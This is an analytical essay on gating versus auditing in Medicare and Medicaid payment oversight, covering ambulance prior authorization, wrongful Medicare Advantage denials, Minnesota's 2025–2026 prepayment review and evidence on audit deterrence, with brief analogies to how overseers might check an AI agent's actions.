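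Patients who still rode ambulances after prior authorization began tended to be sicker, and they rode in fewer months. The median rider used ambulances in six months of the two years before the change and in three months of the two years after. This is consistent with reviewers mostly turning away healthier people.

CMS also paid for an evaluation of the program. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) followed 1.7 million patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers from 2012 to 2019 and compared the pilot states with 13 similar ones. It counted rides to dialysis and repeated rides for other treatments such as chemotherapy. Spending on these rides fell by 77 percent, and total Medicare spending on the patients fell by 2.4 percent. The evaluation estimated total savings of about $1 billion between 2015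 and 2019, compared with administrative costs of less than $40 million a year.

But they also found a possible harm. Among patients with kidney failure, the share who had any emergency dialysis in a year rose by 1.4 percentage points from a baseline of 7.7 percent, an increase of about 19 percent. The share who had scheduled dialysis fell by about 1 percent. The rise appeared after the second year, so it doesn't contradict the findings of Eliason and colleagues, who tested health only in the first year and did not look at emergency dialysis.

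Some patients may have lost rides that they relied on but were not entitled to. Medicare does not pay for an ambulance if the patient could safely travel by car, even if no car is available, so a reviewer who applied the rule correctly could still leave someone with no way to reach dialysis.

On the other hand, Contreary and colleagues found that hospital stays for complications of kidney failure went down, which is hard to explain if patients were missing treatment. Total savings were $1,530 per patient per year, but savings on the rides themselves were only $1,136. It is not obvious how refusing ambulance rides would keep people out of the hospital. The pilot states may have been changing in other ways that the comparison did not capture, which would make both the good and the bad health results less reliable.

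### How far the ambulance result applies

These rides were unusually well suited to checking in advance, partly because a large share of them broke the rules. Reviewers turned down most of the first year's requests, and Deming's rule is to check everything when bad items are common. Contreary and colleagues expected the program to save less in the rest of the country because fewer rides there were improper.

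Each approval also covered many rides. Eliason and colleagues cite earlier estimates that such paperwork costs up to almost $90 per successful request. That is about 2 percent of the roughly $4,100 Medicare pays in a month for a patient who takes 20 rides, but 44 percent of the $205 it pays for a single ride. The question was also fairly simple, because a medical record usually shows whether someone can get out of bed. Approving an AI agent's commands one at a time is more like approving a single ride, unless one approval can safely cover a series of similar commands.

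More importantly, the study compares a gate with lawsuits rather than with routine audits. The government and whistleblowers brought 69 cases over about 25 years, while more than 3,000 companies gave these rides between 2012 and 2017 alone. Medicare could instead have examined a few rides from every company each year and stopped paying those that failed. The study did not test how well that would have worked. It shows that a gate did far better than very rare enforcement with penalties that many companies never paid.

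The threat of prosecution remained in place throughout, so no one tried prior authorization without it. Lawsuits are also harder to study than a program with a fixed starting date, because prosecutors may choose to file where fraud is growing. The researchers looked for evidence of this and found little.

Finally, the researchers could not see the requests themselves, so they could not tell how many of the refused patients needed an ambulance. The gate's false positive rate is therefore unknown.

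### The same review before or after payment

Medicare's claim reviews allow a closer comparison between checking claims before payment and routinely auditing them afterward. GAO reported in 2016 that contractors do nearly the same work in both cases.

When Medicare reviews a claim after paying it, providers can keep the money during an appeal and discuss a finding with the recovery auditor before it becomes final. Some have persuaded auditors to change their minds. CMS says there isn't time for this discussion before payment, when reviewers must decide within 30 days of receiving the records. But reviewing after payment creates more work for Medicare, which has to send a bill, keep track of the debt and sometimes manage a repayment plan.

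GAO concluded that reviews before payment are generally more cost-effective than reviews afterward. This is plausible, but GAO had no reliable figures to test it. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims did most of the reviews before payment, and some did not record what those reviews cost. They also measured savings differently, and two counted the full amount the provider had billed, which one contractor estimated at three to four times what Medicare would have allowed. GAO calculated that recovery auditors found about $14 in improper payments for each dollar they received, but it had no comparable figure for the regional contractors.

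From 2012 to 2014, CMS tried having recovery auditors in 11 states review some claims before payment. The auditors reviewed certain hospital claims and claims for therapy above a yearly limit. CMS paid them a share of the amounts they denied instead of a share of the money they recovered. They completed about 300,000 reviews in 2013 and 2014. CMS ended the trial in 2014 while preparing to sign new contracts.

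Officials at CMS and the auditing companies generally told GAO that the trial was a success. That is weak evidence, since the companies earned fees from the trial and GAO reported no measured effect on improper payments.

The health department, which oversees CMS, rejected GAO's advice to ask Congress to allow such reviews again. It said that other contractors already reviewed claims before payment, and pointed to newer programs to stop improper payments, including prior authorization, stricter screening of providers who want to join Medicare, and software that looks for suspicious billing. The department did not argue that the trial had failed. GAO kept its recommendation.

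### Debts that Medicare never collects

The case for checking before payment depends partly on how much money Medicare fails to get back afterward. Estimates vary widely.

In fiscal 2010, Medicare identified $9.6 billion in overpayments. According to *Medicare's Currently Not Collectible Overpayments*, a 2013 report by the health department's inspector general, $543 million in overpayments became "currently not collectible" that year, meaning the provider had repaid nothing for at least six months after the due date. Medicare rarely recovers this money later. At the seven of 39 contractors that had detailed data, 97 percent of these debts remained unpaid.

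Medicare failed to recover some overpayments for mundane reasons. Contractors told HHS-OIG that letters demanding repayment arrived late or not at all because Medicare had the wrong contact details. They also said they could collect more if they searched for providers under other identification numbers as well as the usual one. California Healthline's *CMS Unlikely To Recover More Than $500M in Overpayments* reports that some providers had gone bankrupt or closed.

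A later audit, HHS-OIG's *CMS Reported Collecting Just Over Half of the $498 Million* (2022), was less favorable to Medicare. It followed up on overpayments that the inspector general had found in earlier audits and CMS had agreed to collect. CMS said it had collected $272 million of the $498 million, but could document only $120 million. CMS disagreed with most of the inspector general's recommendations.

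| Overpayments | Share not collected |
|---|---|
| Found by claim review contractors, fiscal 2007 to 2010 | 6 to 9% judged uncollectible each year |
| Found by inspector general's audits, late 2014 to 2016 | 45% according to CMS, 76% if only documented collections count |
| Owed in 27 ambulance fraud cases | 49% |

The first row covers debts that Medicare had more or less given up on, while the others include debts that it might still collect. Even so, the recoverable share seems to depend heavily on who owes the money. A hospital that wants to keep treating Medicare patients has good reason to settle its debts, whereas the owner of a fraudulent ambulance company can close the company instead of repaying. The providers that Medicare most needs to stop may therefore be the least likely to repay.

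These percentages also leave out overpayments that nobody found. In the ambulance cases, the government collected about half of what defendants owed. But if the researchers' estimates of fraud are right, about 19 in 20 fraudulent companies never became defendants.

### Stopping a fraud that has already begun

An audit can also protect money the payer has not yet sent. CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* reports that in early 2023 the agency noticed a sharp rise in bills for urinary catheters from 15 medical supply companies that had recently changed owners. Investigators concluded that patients had never received the catheters. GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) reports that the companies billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in 2023 and 2024. The alleged fraudsters had acquired the right to bill by buying existing suppliers.

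CMS and its contractors run software that looks for patterns such as a sudden jump in a provider's bills or a provider that bills far more than its peers. CMS says it has no authority to deny an individual claim just because the software flags a suspicious pattern. Instead, investigators look into the provider, and if there is a credible allegation of fraud, CMS can suspend the provider's payments. Medicare then processes the claims but holds the money during the investigation, which can also hurt an honest provider. In the catheter case, CMS later removed the suppliers from Medicare.

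CMS says that the suspensions stopped more than 99 percent of the $4 billion in payments. The rest could still be almost $40 million, but suing the suppliers afterward would probably have left a far larger loss.

This combined an audit with a gate. A bill for a few catheters looks normal, so checking each claim on its own might have found nothing wrong. The fraud became obvious only when someone looked at many claims together. CMS then used what it had learned from the early claims to block payment for the later ones, which it had time to do because Medicare does not pay a claim the moment it arrives. An AI agent's command usually takes effect at once, so an overseer who finds a bad pattern in the log can stop only the agent's later actions.

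However, the suspension did not stop other insurers from paying. Many patients have a second insurer that covers their share of the bill, and those insurers' systems showed the suspended claims as approved. Private insurers told GAO that they may have paid tens of millions of dollars for the catheters. State Medicaid programs, which cover people with low incomes, paid at least $196,000. CMS began telling other insurers about suspended providers in December 2025.

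It is also unclear how much credit the software deserves for noticing the problem. *Urinary Catheter Fraud Sparks Proposed Medicare Payment Changes for ACOs*, from the law firm K&L Gates, says an association of care organizations brought it to CMS. These organizations are groups of doctors and hospitals that earn bonuses for keeping Medicare's costs down, so the false bills threatened their income. Both accounts could be true, since CMS may have seen the rise in billing and also received complaints.

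CMS estimates that its fraud investigations prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments from fiscal 2022 through 2024. GAO did not independently check the estimate, but its report breaks the total into its components.

| Action | Estimated savings |
|---|---|
| Removing providers or pausing their right to bill | $7,962 million |
| Suspending payments | $2,579 million |
| Recovering overpayments | $652 million |
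| Referring cases to law enforcement | $554 million |
| Denying claims automatically | $132 million |
| Reviewing claims before payment | $27 million |

The two largest amounts are projections of what Medicare would have paid if CMS had not acted. The law enforcement figure is an estimate of what courts may order, and the ambulance cases suggest that Medicare will not receive all of it. Only about $811 million, or 7 percent of the total, comes from claims CMS denied and overpayments it recovered.

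The total also depends heavily on one case. About $7 billion of it came from provider removals in fiscal 2024 that CMS did not link to its main fraud detection software, and CMS officials told GAO that most of this involved the catheter suppliers. Stopping these suppliers clearly saved a great deal, but the amount depends on how long they would have kept billing and how much Medicare would have paid before someone else noticed.

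## What claim gates cost patients and providers

Savings estimates leave out the burden on people who did nothing wrong. A check before treatment or payment can wrongly refuse a request, take up a provider's time with paperwork, or delay care and payment even when the request is approved. The inequality for comparing a gate with an audit included terms for wrong blocks and delay, but its cost per check covered only the overseer's spending. It left out the provider's work of gathering records and filling in forms.

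### Refusing care that the rules allow

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients for a fixed monthly payment per member. They require prior authorization for far more services than traditional Medicare does. They also gain when they spend less on care, so they can profit from refusing a request even when the refusal is wrong.

In a 2022 report, HHS-OIG measured how often these refusals are wrong in Medicare Advantage. It randomly sampled 250 refused authorizations and 250 refused payments from one week of June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers, and had doctors and coding specialists review them. Thirteen percent of the refused authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18 percent of the refused payments met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules.

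Some insurers applied stricter clinical criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already had enough to justify the service. The incorrect payment denials came from routine mistakes, such as an employee overlooking a document or someone setting up software incorrectly.

KFF, a health policy research organization, counted nearly 53 million authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. The insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

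People choose which refusals to appeal, so the appealed cases may be very different from the rest, and the share of all refusals that are wrong may not be four in five.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

Suppose that every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right. Then at least 93 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. The 885 that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9 to about 98 percent.

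Even 9 percent could be too high, because a doctor can win an appeal by sending a test result that was missing from the first request. In that case, the insurer may have answered correctly on the evidence it had. The figure could also be too low, because some patients with a good case give up, pay for the service themselves or accept a different treatment.

HHS-OIG avoided the problem by sampling from all refusals. If the 13 percent error rate it found still held in 2024, 130 of the 1,000 refusals would have been wrong, and appeals would have corrected at most 93 of them. At least 37 patients would have gone without an approval they were entitled to under the rules.

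About 13 percent of refusals were wrong, so the insurers' precision was about 87 percent. Their false positive rate, the share of acceptable requests that they refused, was much lower. Thirteen percent of 4.1 million refusals is about 530,000 wrong refusals, out of roughly 49 million requests that deserved approval, or about 1.1 percent. This estimate assumes that the 2019 error rate applied in 2024 and that every approved request was acceptable. A patient whose request is refused therefore has about a 1 in 8 chance that the refusal is wrong, even though insurers wrongly refuse about 1 acceptable request in 100.

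An insurer could measure its own error rate by repeating HHS-OIG's review. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, recently reviewed how it writes the medical policies behind its decisions and found minor problems. That review was easier to do, but it did not check how staff apply the policies to actual requests. HHS-OIG found mistakes both in policies and in how they were applied, so good written policies alone would not prevent them all.

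How much a wrong refusal hurts depends on the service. Eliason and colleagues found no clear harm to health in the first year after Medicare began refusing ambulance rides. But a patient who is wrongly refused intensive rehabilitation after a stroke and wins an appeal months later has still gone those months without it.

### Reviewers who earn more by refusing

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began testing a form of prior authorization in which the reviewers have a direct financial interest in the outcome. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers services that CMS considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. As with scheduled ambulance rides, a provider can skip the prior authorization request and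 have the claim reviewed before payment instead.

Technology companies use AI to help run the reviews, but a human clinician must make any decision to refuse. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work.

This is nearly the opposite of how Medicare pays its recovery auditors, who earn nothing by preventing an overpayment. A WISeR company earns money when it prevents a payment but nothing directly when it approves a service that a patient needs. If few patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, the company may earn as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one.

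The quality adjustment is supposed to offset this incentive, and it may, if it costs a company more than a wrong refusal earns. The number of refusals and the dollars saved are not evidence of whether it does offset the incentive, because both go up when reviewers refuse too much. A random sample of the refusals, checked by clinicians the companies do not pay, would be much better evidence.

The same problem could arise with a gate that checks an AI agent's actions. A vendor that advertises how many dangerous actions its classifier blocked has a reason to count harmless actions as dangerous.

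### The price of the paperwork

Reviews create work for other people even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) compares the cost of that work with the savings in Medicare's prescription drug program. Such comparisons are usually difficult because people who choose a plan with few restrictions may differ from those who choose a strict one. But Medicare randomly assigns many low-income patients to a default drug plan. Some of these plans required prior authorization for a given drug and others did not, so the researchers could compare similar people.

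Patients who faced a restriction on a drug used it 26.8 percent less. About half of the patients deterred by the restriction took a related drug instead, and the other half took no drug. Prior authorization reduced drug spending by $96 per patient per year, or 3.6 percent, while the paperwork cost about $10.

On those numbers, the paperwork is clearly worth it for whoever pays for the drugs. Prior authorization did more good than harm overall only if the drugs patients gave up were worth less to them than the remaining $86 a year. Spending data can't be used to tell whether they were, especially for patients who ended up with no drug. Some of those patients may have avoided a useless prescription, while others may have gone without a drug they needed because their doctor did not want to do the paperwork.

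The harm can also reach people who have never had a request refused. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) followed claims as insurers denied them and doctors resubmitted them. They added the payments doctors never collected to the estimated cost of disputing the rest.

| Insurer | Share of revenue doctors lose to billing problems |
|---|---|
| Medicaid | 18% |
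| Medicare | 4.7% |
| Commercial insurers | 2.4% |

Billing Medicaid is much harder in some states than in others. A study of doctors who moved between states, and of medical practices with offices in more than one state, found that doctors were less willing to accept Medicaid patients where billing was harder. Differences in billing difficulty explained as much of the variation in doctors' willingness as differences in how much Medicaid paid did.

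These denials came after treatment, so the patients involved had already seen a doctor. The harm fell on later Medicaid patients, who had more trouble finding one. Anyone looking only at the program's budget would miss this effect, or even count it as a saving, because patients who can't find a doctor don't generate claims.

The two studies are compatible. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied a check on particular drugs, many of which have substitutes, and found that the paperwork cost little and the savings were substantial. Dunn and colleagues studied the total burden of getting paid. One more form may cost little even though all the forms together drive doctors away, and no single insurer or program has much reason to consider the total burden.

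### Minnesota stops the checks

Delay is the least visible of the three costs when a check works smoothly. Minnesota's experience shows what can happen when it doesn't.

On October 29, 2025, after a series of fraud scandals in Minnesota's social programs, Governor Tim Walz announced a prepayment review for 14 Medicaid services that the state considered high-risk. They included autism therapy, personal care at home, night supervision and rides to medical appointments. The state already ran more than 700 automated checks on each claim, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Program Integrity* (2025). The state hired Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, to analyze the claims every two weeks and flag suspicious ones, but state officials would make the final decisions.

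The department had 30 days to pay or deny a simple claim and 90 days for a complicated one. It warned providers that it might hold some claims for up to 90 days, but said that it was not holding every claim that long and that they should keep billing as usual.

On December 30, Minnesota's DHS suspended every payment for 14 Medicaid services. Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026) reports that providers had expected the state to hold only suspicious claims and learned a few days before payday that it was holding all of them. One home care agency in St. Paul, with 45 clients, paid its workers once from its reserves and then could not promise the next payroll. Some workers stopped coming, and the owner tried to care for their clients himself. Another agency was missing more than $200,000, nearly everything it had expected from the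 state at the end of December. A manager at a third organization said he had spoken to a provider who took out a second mortgage to pay staff.

Payments resumed for some providers in mid-January. According to the providers' trade association, the state had moved up the deadline for submitting claims over Christmas without telling them, so claims from December 24 and 25 missed the first round. The association said this left out about 40 percent of the December claims.

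Most of this damage came from the way the state introduced the check. The slides for *House Human Services Committee Hearing* (Connolly, 2026) list a normal timetable of about five days for Optum's analysis and five more for state staff to review each flagged claim. With advance notice, providers could have saved or borrowed to cover a delay of that length. John Connolly, then the state's Medicaid director, called it a one-time delay.

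The delay was permanent in one sense, though. The state used to pay every two weeks for claims from the previous two weeks, and now it pays for claims from the two weeks before that. Providers are paid regularly again, but they are always waiting for an extra two weeks of income.

The 14 services cost $9.4 billion over the 46 months that Optum studied, or about $94 million every two weeks. If providers had to borrow that amount at 8 percent interest, they would pay about $7.5 million a year in total, more than three times the $2.3 million value of Optum's one-year contract. The state's budget for the review includes none of that interest.

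### What 100,000 claims yielded

By February, Optum and the state were processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. In the first cycle, they denied just over 70 claims, or about 0.07 percent, and flagged none for fraud, according to testimony reported by Minnesota Reformer (2026).

The count is not exact. Connolly said in January that the state rejected only about 20 claims in the first round. Becker's put the number of claims in that round at more than 80,000 in *Optum begins Minnesota Medicaid audit*. Depending on which figures are right, the state denied between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 5,000 of the claims it delayed.

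Optum flagged many more items than the state denied. Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026) lists 6,453 suspicious claim lines (individual billed items) in the first batch. The state's existing system had already marked 1,642 of them for denial and suspended another 1,509. That left 3,302 lines, worth about $156,000, that the state would otherwise have paid. These are the best measure of what the new screening could have added in that batch, though state staff still had to decide which were improper.

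The January batch had 12,281 suspicious lines worth $2.67 million, 83 percent of it for autism therapy. Optum ran 28 tests on this batch instead of 14, so the increase does not show that billing got worse.

A yield of 0.07 percent could mean that improper claims were rare, that the screening missed them, or that the state was still investigating. Federal reviewers found an improper payment rate of about 2.1 percent across Minnesota's Medicaid program, compared with 6.1 percent nationally, according to the department's *Federal review determines rate of improper payments in Minnesota's Medicaid program* (2026). If 2.1 percent of the 100,000 claims had been improper, the first cycle's denials would have caught about 1 in 30 of those 2,100 claims. The comparison is rough because the federal rate measures dollars across all services and includes some payments that CMS says might have been allowable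 with complete paperwork. Still, it suggests that a low yield is weak evidence of honest billing.

Finding no fraud is even less informative, because a claim for therapy that never took place can look exactly like a claim for therapy that did. The catheter suppliers gave themselves away by billing for enormous quantities, which a careful fraudster would avoid. The state's procedure allows staff to ask patients whether they received a service, which could expose a false claim that the software would pass, but staff do this only after something has raised suspicion.

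### A rule that almost every claim fails

Optum also searched the 46 months of past claims for problems, mostly to develop its tests. More than 90 percent of the autism therapy claims did not clearly match the state's policies. Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) separates two very different kinds of problem, so this figure is not necessarily evidence of enormous fraud.

| | Autism therapy | All 14 services |
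|---|---|---|
| Payments that broke a clearly stated rule | $8.6 million | $52.3 million |
| Payments that clearer rules might have stopped | $1.05 billion | $1.75 billion |

For autism therapy, the second amount is more than 120 times the first. It consists of payments that the state's system would probably have denied or reduced under more precise policies. Some of these payments may have been fraudulent and others proper. Providers can't follow an unwritten billing limit, and reviewers can't fairly enforce one. Optum warned that neither amount implies fraud, waste or abuse, and that its counts may include duplicates.

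A test that flags 90 percent of claims is also almost useless for finding the improper ones. Suppose 10 percent of autism claims were improper and the test caught every one. Only 1 in 9 flagged claims would be improper, compared with 1 in 10 claims chosen at random. Holding all the flagged claims would stop nearly every provider's income to find the small share that were improper.

The department seems to have understood this. It said in *Minnesota advances work on Medicaid anti-fraud systems* (2026) that a flag does not mean a service was inappropriate. Connolly said the state might have to clarify its policies to avoid stopping claims that deserved approval, or train providers to file claims properly. The state should do that work before it starts using a gate, at least if the gate delays payments. The overseer of an AI agent also needs to clarify the rules first, because a classifier instructed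 to block "anything risky" will either stop most useful work or apply a definition of risk that the overseer didn't choose.

### The case for screening anyway

Minnesota officials argue that the program is meant to stop improper payments before they go out, so the number of denials is the wrong way to judge it. In the words of Connolly's slides, "The less we pay and chase, the better." A former federal prosecutor who had handled several of the state's fraud cases said in December 2025 that he suspected at least $9 billion in fraud in the 14 programs since 2018. If he was even partly right, the state could not expect to recover most of it. Shireen Gandhi, who then led the department, expected the review to catch more fraud as the system matured.

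Screening may also deter people from submitting false claims. If so, a successful program would deny very few claims, because people would not submit the worst ones. Optum pointed out that payments for the 14 services fell by more than $165 million from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, and attributed this to a decline in inappropriate billing.

Deterrence may well explain some of that fall. Claims rejected by the new review can't account for a fall this large, because Optum delivered its first prepayment findings on December 31, the last day of the quarter. But the state also closed its housing support program after October 31 because of widespread fraud, cut off payments to many individual providers during 2025, and suspended all payments for the 14 services on December 30. A payment delayed by three weeks also looks like a saving if the delay pushes it into the next quarter. To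 separate deterrence from delay, someone would have to wait until all the claims had come in, then compare the services that providers delivered in each quarter.

The screening would not have to deter much improper billing to be worthwhile. Optum's contract costs $2.3 million a year, and the 14 services cost about $2.45 billion a year, so preventing improper payments worth about 0.1 percent of spending would cover the contract. Adding the providers' borrowing costs brings the total to about $9.8 million, or 0.4 percent of spending. The clear rule violations that Optum found came to 0.56 percent of spending, so preventing about seven-tenths of them would cover both costs.

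Denials at the first cycle's rate of 70 every two weeks would save far less than the contract costs. There would be about 1,800 a year, and each would have to save almost $1,300 to pay for the contract alone, but the lines that Optum flagged in January averaged about $218. These calculations leave out the cost of the state's own staff and any harm to patients whose caregivers stopped coming, which is probably the largest loss and the hardest to price.

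### Later in 2026

The department had expected to finish the prepayment system by the end of 2026. A plan it submitted in May, which CMS (2026) approved in August, describes Optum's reports as a regular part of the department's work. State officials had promoted the review as "AI-enabled", but according to the plan, the department's current analytics follow fixed rules and do not include machine learning or automated decisions.

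Between January 2025 and July 2026, the state stopped payments to 745 providers because of credible allegations of fraud, according to the department's *Medicaid Program Integrity Update* (2026). That is a much stronger result than 70 denied claims, but these cases can begin with tips, audits or site visits as well as prepayment flags, and many began before the new review existed. The department's web page *Program integrity*, which has enforcement figures through late October, reports $2.29 in recoveries and avoided costs for every dollar spent on investigators. It gives no total for claims denied in prepayment review, so it doesn't show whether the yield improved.

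Between January and May 2026, the state also reexamined about 5,600 providers of high-risk services, using background checks, new paperwork and unannounced visits. It removed 3,411 of them from Medicaid. The department's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026), which includes answers to its critics, reports that most had failed to complete the paperwork, supply documents or pass the visit. Officials referred 59 of the removed providers, or 1.7 percent, to the inspector general for further investigation.

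| | End of May 2026 | October 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that passed | 2,061 | 3,896 |
| Removed, with an appeal still open | | 852 |
| Removed, with no further right to appeal | | 709 |

More than half of the providers that the state removed had met its requirements by October, so the check removed a large number of providers that the state was willing to have back. As with insurers' reversals, the original decisions may still have followed the rules, since many providers probably sent in whatever had been missing. According to Winona Radio, Connolly acknowledged to lawmakers that some legitimate providers had temporarily lost payments, which disrupted care. He said the state had five months for a job that usually takes up to two years.

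CMS set the deadline. It had threatened to withhold $2 billion if Minnesota did not carry out a plan to fix its programs, and state officials said they could not risk asking for more time. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) reports that CMS still held back $549.7 million between February and July, of which the state has contested $519.2 million. In November, CMS refused outright to reimburse more than $112 million, according to MPR News' *Trump administration denies Minnesota more than $112M in Medicaid reimbursements* (2026). CMS was therefore holding back Minnesota's money while the state held back payments to providers, and state officials could see the penalty for letting fraud through much more clearly than the penalty for stopping honest providers.

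### Cutting off a provider on suspicion

Suspending all of a provider's payments does more damage than denying individual claims, because few providers can survive for long without income. Federal rules generally require a state to suspend Medicaid payments when it finds a credible allegation of fraud. The state can make an exception for good cause, for instance if the suspension would leave patients without care.

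In June 2013, New Mexico suspended payments to 15 organizations that together provided most of the mental health and addiction treatment in its Medicaid program. An outside auditor had reported about $36 million in overpayments, and the state said there were credible allegations of fraud. The state brought in companies from Arizona to take over the work. Several of the 15 closed or handed over their clinics, and many patients had to change therapists or lost treatment.

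The state's attorney general then investigated the organizations one at a time and by 2016 had cleared all 15 of fraud. His office found some billing mistakes, but they involved far less money than the auditor had reported. The state later paid to settle lawsuits from some of the providers, and several of the Arizona companies eventually also left.

The investigation took almost three years, but the providers had payrolls to meet every few weeks. For most of them, the suspension effectively decided the outcome, and the attorney general's findings came too late to matter. Patients in New Mexico lost their clinics. Medicare's suspension of the catheter suppliers did no such damage, partly because the evidence was stronger and partly because patients lost nothing when the payments ended.

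Minnesota has tried to reduce this harm. Since November 2025, state officials have contacted county leaders before suspending payments to a residential provider, so that case managers can find other places for the residents. According to Connolly's slides, the residents in recent cases were mostly not receiving the services they needed anyway. Contacting counties first makes a suspension slower but much easier to correct. The rough equivalent for AI agents is that an overseer who revokes an agent's permissions in the middle of a task should know what the agent has left half finished.

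### Bills that arrive years later

An honest provider is not necessarily better off with audits. The provider can keep working and get paid, but it spends the money, mostly on wages, and may have to repay it long afterward.

Optum's review of past claims found about $24 million in payments that broke clear rules at 272 companies that drive patients to appointments, an average of $88,000 each. The claims went back as far as January 2022. Optum said the state should not expect to recover all of this money, but a company billed for $88,000 would have to pay it from current income and could not ask its drivers to return their pay.

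The average company had more than 2,300 of these improper claim lines, worth about $37 each. Many may have repeated the same mistake. If a check had rejected the first one, the company would have lost $37 and learned the rule.

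## How audits change later behavior

A company that has to repay money for an old mistake has a reason not to repeat it. Audits can therefore save money by deterring improper claims, but the amount recovered doesn't include those savings. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) measured them for Medicare's recovery auditors, contractors who review paid claims for a share of what they recover. The savings from claims that hospitals stopped submitting were two and a half to eight times the amount the auditors recovered.

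### Auditing hospital stays

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment but generally not on how long the patient stays. Stays of up to two days were therefore very profitable. Relative to the hospital's costs, Medicare paid about twice as much for them as for longer stays. MedPAC argued that hospitals were admitting patients for short stays because of the profit. In 2011, Medicare allowed recovery auditors to take back payments for stays that patients had not needed. The amount auditors reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

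Four private firms did the audits, each in its own region. Their software flagged suspicious claims that Medicare had already paid. A nurse or medical coder then usually asked the hospital for the patient's records and decided whether the payment was wrong. In 2011, these reviewers found nothing wrong in 57 percent of cases, an overpayment in 37 percent and an underpayment in 6 percent. An overpaid hospital had to return the money but owed no further penalty, and it could appeal.

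### Neighbors with different auditors

The auditors chose hospitals with questionable claims, so comparing heavily audited hospitals with the rest would be misleading. Shi instead compared hospitals near the borders between the four regions. In 2011, the auditors examined 2.16 percent of the average hospital's claims from the previous few years, but the average was 3.3 percent in the West and 1.4 percent in the South. The firms' different backgrounds may explain some of the gap, since one was mainly a debt collector and another analyzed health care data.

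The study covers 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border and compares each with the hospitals up to 100 miles away on the other side. One hospital in Oklahoma, for example, had an audit rate of 1.44 percent, while its neighbors in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. A hospital's audit rate still partly reflects its own billing, so Shi predicted it from the rates of other hospitals in the same state. Admissions on both sides of the borders followed similar trends before 2011, which makes it more likely that the audits caused the differences that appeared afterward.

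The table shows how admissions changed at hospitals with an audit rate one percentage point higher in 2011.

| Year | All Medicare admissions | Short stays |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | down 1.1% | down 1.4% |
| 2012 | down 1.9% | down 4.6% |
| 2013 | down 1.9% | down 2.8% |
| 2014 | down 1.1% | down 2.4% |
| 2015 | down 1.9% | down 2.1% |

For a hospital with 3,000 Medicare admissions a year, one more percentage point meant about 120 more audits in 2011 and about 57 fewer admissions a year by 2012. Some of the drop in admissions may come from audits after 2011, which also differed between regions.

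Medicare cut back the audits sharply in 2014 and 2015, but admissions did not clearly recover. The estimates for all admissions in those two years are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The evidence that short stays fell is stronger, especially for 2014.

### What Medicare saved

Shi estimates that each dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24 to $29. The range reflects a 2014 deal in which Medicare offered to return part of the money it had reclaimed if hospitals dropped their appeals. The lower figure assumes Medicare gave back 68 percent, and the higher one assumes it kept everything. The amounts below are per hospital through 2015, for a one-percentage-point increase in auditing.

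| | Medicare returns 68% | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to the auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from fewer admissions | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from fewer admissions | 89% | 72% |

Anyone who counted only the reclaimed payments would have put the return at between $2.60 and $8.20 per dollar.

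Hospitals paid much more than Medicare did. They spent about $455,000 on compliance for each extra percentage point of auditing, or $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Adding this to the auditors' fees lowers the savings to about $4 or $5 per dollar spent.

Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 and then fell back, even though the audits continued. The audits also made hospitals about 2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade software that checks whether a stay would meet the insurer's rules while a doctor is still deciding whether to admit the patient. This may be why admissions stayed down when the audits slowed, since a hospital had little reason to remove software it had already paid for. Hospitals may also have kept admissions down because they knew that auditors could look back three years and because Medicare had called the 2014 pause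 temporary.

### Did patients lose care they needed?

To test for harm, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. If a patient's time in the hospital included two midnights, auditors could no longer question whether the stay was necessary. The clock started when the patient arrived at the emergency department. Someone who arrived at 11:30 p.m. reached a second midnight after about 24 hours, while someone who arrived an hour later needed almost 48. Patients who arrived just after midnight therefore faced a higher audit risk, although they were otherwise much like those who arrived just before.

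Shi compared these two groups in Florida, using about 1.25 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. After the rule began, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, and those patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

The average result is weak evidence of safety because admissions fell by only 7 per 1,000 patients, and the margin of error allows for about 5 more patients per 1,000 returning. Shi ran a stronger test on patients of medium severity, for whom the admission decision was closest. Their chance of admission fell by up to 5 percentage points, or a quarter, but Shi found no clear rise in return visits.

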